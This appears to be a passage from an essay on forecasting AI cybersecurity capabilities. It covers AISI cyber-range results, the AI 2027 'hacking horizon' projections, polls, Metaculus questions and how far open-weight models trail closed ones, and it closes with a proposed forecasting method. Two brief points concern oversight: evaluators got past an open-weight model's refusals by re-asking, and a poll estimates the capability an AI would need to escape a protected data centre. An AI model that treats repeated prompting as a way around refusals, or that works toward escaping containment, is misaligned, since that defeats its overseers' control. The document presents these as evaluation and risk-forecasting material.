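AISI had expected the Zero Energy range to outlast every model released in 2026, but models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Straits Times. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to hold "for a lot longer", according to Engadget. AISI had also raised its forecasts of cyber progress repeatedly during the year, and progress still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. These repeated upward revisions suggest a bias toward underestimating progress, because a forecaster whose errors came only from chance would revise down about as often as up.

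Others made the same kind of mistake. The International AI Safety Report's doubts about AI and encryption were proved wrong after about four months. Axios quotes a similar point from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

These examples may make forecasters look worse than they are, because surprises get more publicity. A cyber range that resisted every model for two years would not make the news, and neither would a forecast that was roughly right. In October 2025 Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned that AI would reveal more flaws than organisations could sort and fix, according to The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’*. A year later, open-source maintainers had thousands of unresolved reports from Anthropic alone. But Whitehouse gave no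 date or number, so nobody can score his warning precisely.

A fairer check is to collect forecasts in advance and score all of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* does this for 38 questions from a 2022 tournament. On three tests of language models, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, subject experts had put the chance of models reaching the scores they did at 21% to 44%. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, had put it at only 7% to 20%. Both groups expected slower progress, but none of the three tests covered cybersecurity.

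In a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, people forecast the best score that AI would reach on Cybench by the end of 2025. Cybench is a cybersecurity test of 40 puzzles from four professional capture-the-flag contests. The score rose faster than their combined forecast, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

Some forecasters in the same survey erred in the other direction. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project, who came tenth of 413 forecasters, expected too much progress on a test of repairing software, and two of his colleagues there expected too much on a test of AI research skills. The group had published a detailed scenario called AI 2027 in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), it found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as expected.

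So people who expected fairly steady progress have tended to predict advances too late, while those who expected an explosion have tended to predict them too early. Most of the known errors in cybersecurity forecasts are underestimates, which is a good reason to move a cautious forecast earlier but not to adopt the boldest one.

### What the published forecasts ask

The boldest dated forecast comes from Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, which is the part of AI 2027 about cybersecurity. It uses a measure called the "hacking horizon". An AI has a hacking horizon of five hours if it can do half of the hacking tasks that take a top team of five people five hours, without using more time or money than they would. For the best internal model at the leading American company, Dean projects:

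| Date | Hacking horizon | Assumed speed-up of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 2 times |
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 5 times |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 25 times |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 1,000 times |

Nobody has timed five-person teams on a broad set of hacking tasks, so it's hard to tell whether AI has reached the December 2026 figure. One rough comparison suggests the figure wasn't too ambitious. AISI thinks one expert would need up to 20 hours to finish The Last Ones, which would be up to four hours for a team of five if they could divide the work perfectly. Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts by May 2026, but this is only one network, and it had no defenders.

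The later figures are much weaker because they don't continue any trend in hacking. Cybench can't measure further progress once a model scores 100%, so after that Dean extends the horizon using the assumed speed-up of AI research. A rise from 24 hours to 400 in four months means doubling every month. If AI doesn't speed up research 25-fold by next August, the forecast loses its basis. If the whole timetable ran at 65% of its pace, the 400-hour horizon would move from August 2027 to about November 2028.

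Dean also converts the horizon into the number of top hackers the AI could replace for a day, and gets 250 for August 2027 (400 hours times five people, divided by an eight-hour day). But Dean's definition of replacing hackers requires the AI to succeed at 95% of tasks, while the horizon requires only 50%. If success fell with task length as in METR's formula with a β of 1, the 95% horizon would be one-nineteenth as long, and the AI could replace only about 13 hackers.

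Dean reports forecasts from two small polls at security workshops, with 30 and ten participants. The public forecasting site Metaculus has two questions, *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* and *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*. The second is about a "Medium" or higher rating for cyber risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* contains the largest recent survey, which covers experts, superforecasters and the public. An assessment by the British government's NCSC covers the period to 2027 and gives its forecasts in words instead of percentages.

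| Source | Date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, workshop poll | November 2024 | Whether a state will probably steal the parameters of a leading AI model from an American company before 2030 | 78% of 27 people agreed |
| Dean, workshop poll | January 2025 | How long a hacking task an AI must be able to do before it could escape a well-protected data centre | About 303 days for a top team |
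| Metaculus | For the end of 2025 | Best score on Cybench | 82.6% (nine forecasters) |
| Metaculus | For the end of 2025 | OpenAI rates a model "Medium" or higher for cyber risk before adding safeguards | Yes (eight forecasters) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
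| NCSC | For the period to 2027 | AI tools help more states and other groups to break into systems | "Highly likely" |

None of these questions is about when AI will be better than the best hacker, let alone the best specialist in every field. The 78% is the share of people who agreed with a statement, not the probability of theft. The 303 days describe how capable an AI would have to be, not when it will reach that level. A model could score 100% on Cybench without being any good at monitoring a network.

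Forecasts of damage are an especially poor substitute for forecasts of skill. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the cybercrime losses that people would report to the FBI in 2031. The median forecast was $46 billion if AI progressed slowly until 2030, and $70 billion, only about 50% more, if AI came to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. Losses had roughly doubled in three years, to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the same growth until 2031 would take them to about $85 billion. So the experts expected losses to grow more slowly than before, even in the second scenario. They evidently thought that much besides AI's skill would determine the damage.

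Serious damage can also come long before AI leads in every field. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* examines how AI could help people build self-spreading programs that destroy data. The main obstacle it identifies is the need for an exploit that works on widely used software, gives the attacker extensive control and requires no action from the victim. An AI that removed this obstacle might still be worse than people at investigating intrusions. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold also covers only attack, and a model can reach it without outperforming any particular person.

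Official statements set even lower standards. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, said jointly with the Bank of England and the Treasury that current models already exceed "what a skilled practitioner could achieve", but a skilled practitioner is far less capable than the best specialist. In April 2026 the UK government told business leaders to plan for AI abilities to "rapidly increase over the next year". Its letter gave a doubling time of four months, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. That figure presumably refers to AISI's estimates of task length, because there is no agreed unit for measuring cyber ability as a whole.

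### How far open-weight models trail

Even if a closed model led in every field, most attackers might not have access to it. How soon they would get a similar model depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In July 2026, AISI estimated that gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

| Open-weight model | Closed model it matched on narrow tasks | Closed model it matched on The Last Ones |
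|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6, four months older | Claude Opus 4.5, nearly seven months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, five months older | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven months older |

The study of offensive time horizons that Clark discusses finds a similar gap of 5.7 months for GLM-5, an earlier model. The gap is larger on long attacks than on short tasks, although AISI has only a few cyber ranges and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks cyber skill or because it plans poorly. Safeguards hardly slowed the tests, since V4-Pro refused only some tasks, usually in reverse engineering, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

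Help Net Security reports that the NCSC used a gap of four to six months to predict that open-weight models will "likely" match GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills during 2027. Astra came out in September 2026, so adding AISI's gap of four to seven months would give a date between January and April 2027.

That could be too early. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the gap had stayed at four to seven months, an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview should have appeared between August and November 2026. In July Kimi K3 was still far behind, and by late October AISI's blog listed no newer test of an open-weight model's cyber skills. The NCSC's window of a whole year is more sensible than a date in the spring.

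The gap in ability can also grow while the gap in months stays the same. A model five months behind has roughly half the best horizon if that horizon doubles every 4.7 months, but less than a quarter if it doubles every 2.4 months.

### The case for fast spread and the case for delay

Cryptanalysis provides the best evidence that AI's lead could spread quickly. Models went from failing at basic ciphers to producing original results in about a year. Claude Opus 5 became much better at exploitation without training on cyber tasks, which suggests developers needn't train a model for each field separately. Low scores can also rise abruptly. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run.

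The Straits Times reports that AISI said in December it had no evidence that the acceleration would slow. That is a fair description of the fields AISI measures, but it only weakly supports a forecast about other fields, because there is hardly any evidence that progress in them has accelerated.

The best evidence for delay is Irregular's comparison of Sol and Astra, in which evasion hardly improved while network attacks and exploitation reached 100%. An attacker with Astra would still have to get into a company's network and then, in AISI's words (quoted by Mathur), "avoid or outpace" the people watching it.

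The National Academies expect AI to favour attackers in the near term and perhaps defenders in the longer term, if people keep investing in better tools and coordination. Defence also faces delays because much of the work depends on other people's decisions, such as when to shut down a pump, and a more capable model can't always speed those up. Such delays affect how soon AI improves a company's security more than how soon it becomes a better analyst than people. They would also make it harder to tell when AI has become the better analyst, since the results would take longer to appear.

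The best evidence for each case comes from a different kind of work. Success is often quick to check in cryptanalysis but slow to check in evasion. It's quite possible that AI will soon lead in exploitation and cryptanalysis but trail the best people at long-term evasion for years. But the evidence for such a long delay is still thin, because it comes from few evasion exercises.

### Forecasting one field at a time

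AISI's trend shows how quickly models improve at the self-contained tasks in its suite, but not their starting level or rate of progress at anything else.

Irregular's results show that forecasts of AI's evasion skill can be far off if they assume it will improve as fast as exploitation. On FrontierCyber, the share of challenges solved rose from 15% for Sol to 38% for Astra, which multiplied the odds of success by about 3.5. Applying the same improvement to Sol's evasion score of 51% would predict 78% for Astra, but Astra scored 52%.

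A forecast of when AI will lead in every field depends as much on how the fields are connected as on the forecast for each one. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' definition of cybersecurity superintelligence covers at least 15 combinations of discipline and sector. If AI has a 90% chance of leading in each of them by some date, and the fields are independent, its chance of leading in all 15 is 21%. If AI's skills in these fields all depend on the same general ability and rise together, the chance is close to 90%. It is unsettled whether cyber skill comes from general ability or targeted training, and the answer could change such a forecast more than fourfold.

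*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a method that could help with these forecasts. It presents nine models of cyberattacks, each divided into steps using MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Experts estimate how an AI with a given benchmark score would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the resulting harm. They use the Delphi method, in which they make estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own.

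Forecasters could adapt this to predict skill instead of harm:

1. Choose a test for each field that the best models still often fail, and give leading specialists the same test.
2. Estimate when a model will beat the specialists' score, using only results from that field where enough exist.
3. Ask experts how likely it is that a model with that score would also beat specialists at real work.
4. Estimate how strongly progress in each field goes with progress in the others.
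5. Publish the forecasts before the results arrive, then score every one, including those for tests that no model passes.

Suppose forecasters gave a 60% chance that a model would beat engineers at running a simulated water plant by the end of 2028. If experts thought such a model had a 50% chance of also beating engineers at a real plant, the forecast for that field would be 30%, ignoring models that could lead at the real plant without passing the simulated test. Reporting the two estimates separately would show whether people disagreed about the pace of AI or about the realism of the test.

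In some fields, forecasters don't yet have published human results to compare with those of AI. Models have plenty of room to improve on Irregular's evasion exercises, but nobody has published human scores for them. In industrial control, models have finished Cooling Tower, but nobody has published results for specialists under the same conditions. Forecasters would have to rely almost entirely on expert judgement in these fields, and should give much wider ranges than for exploitation.
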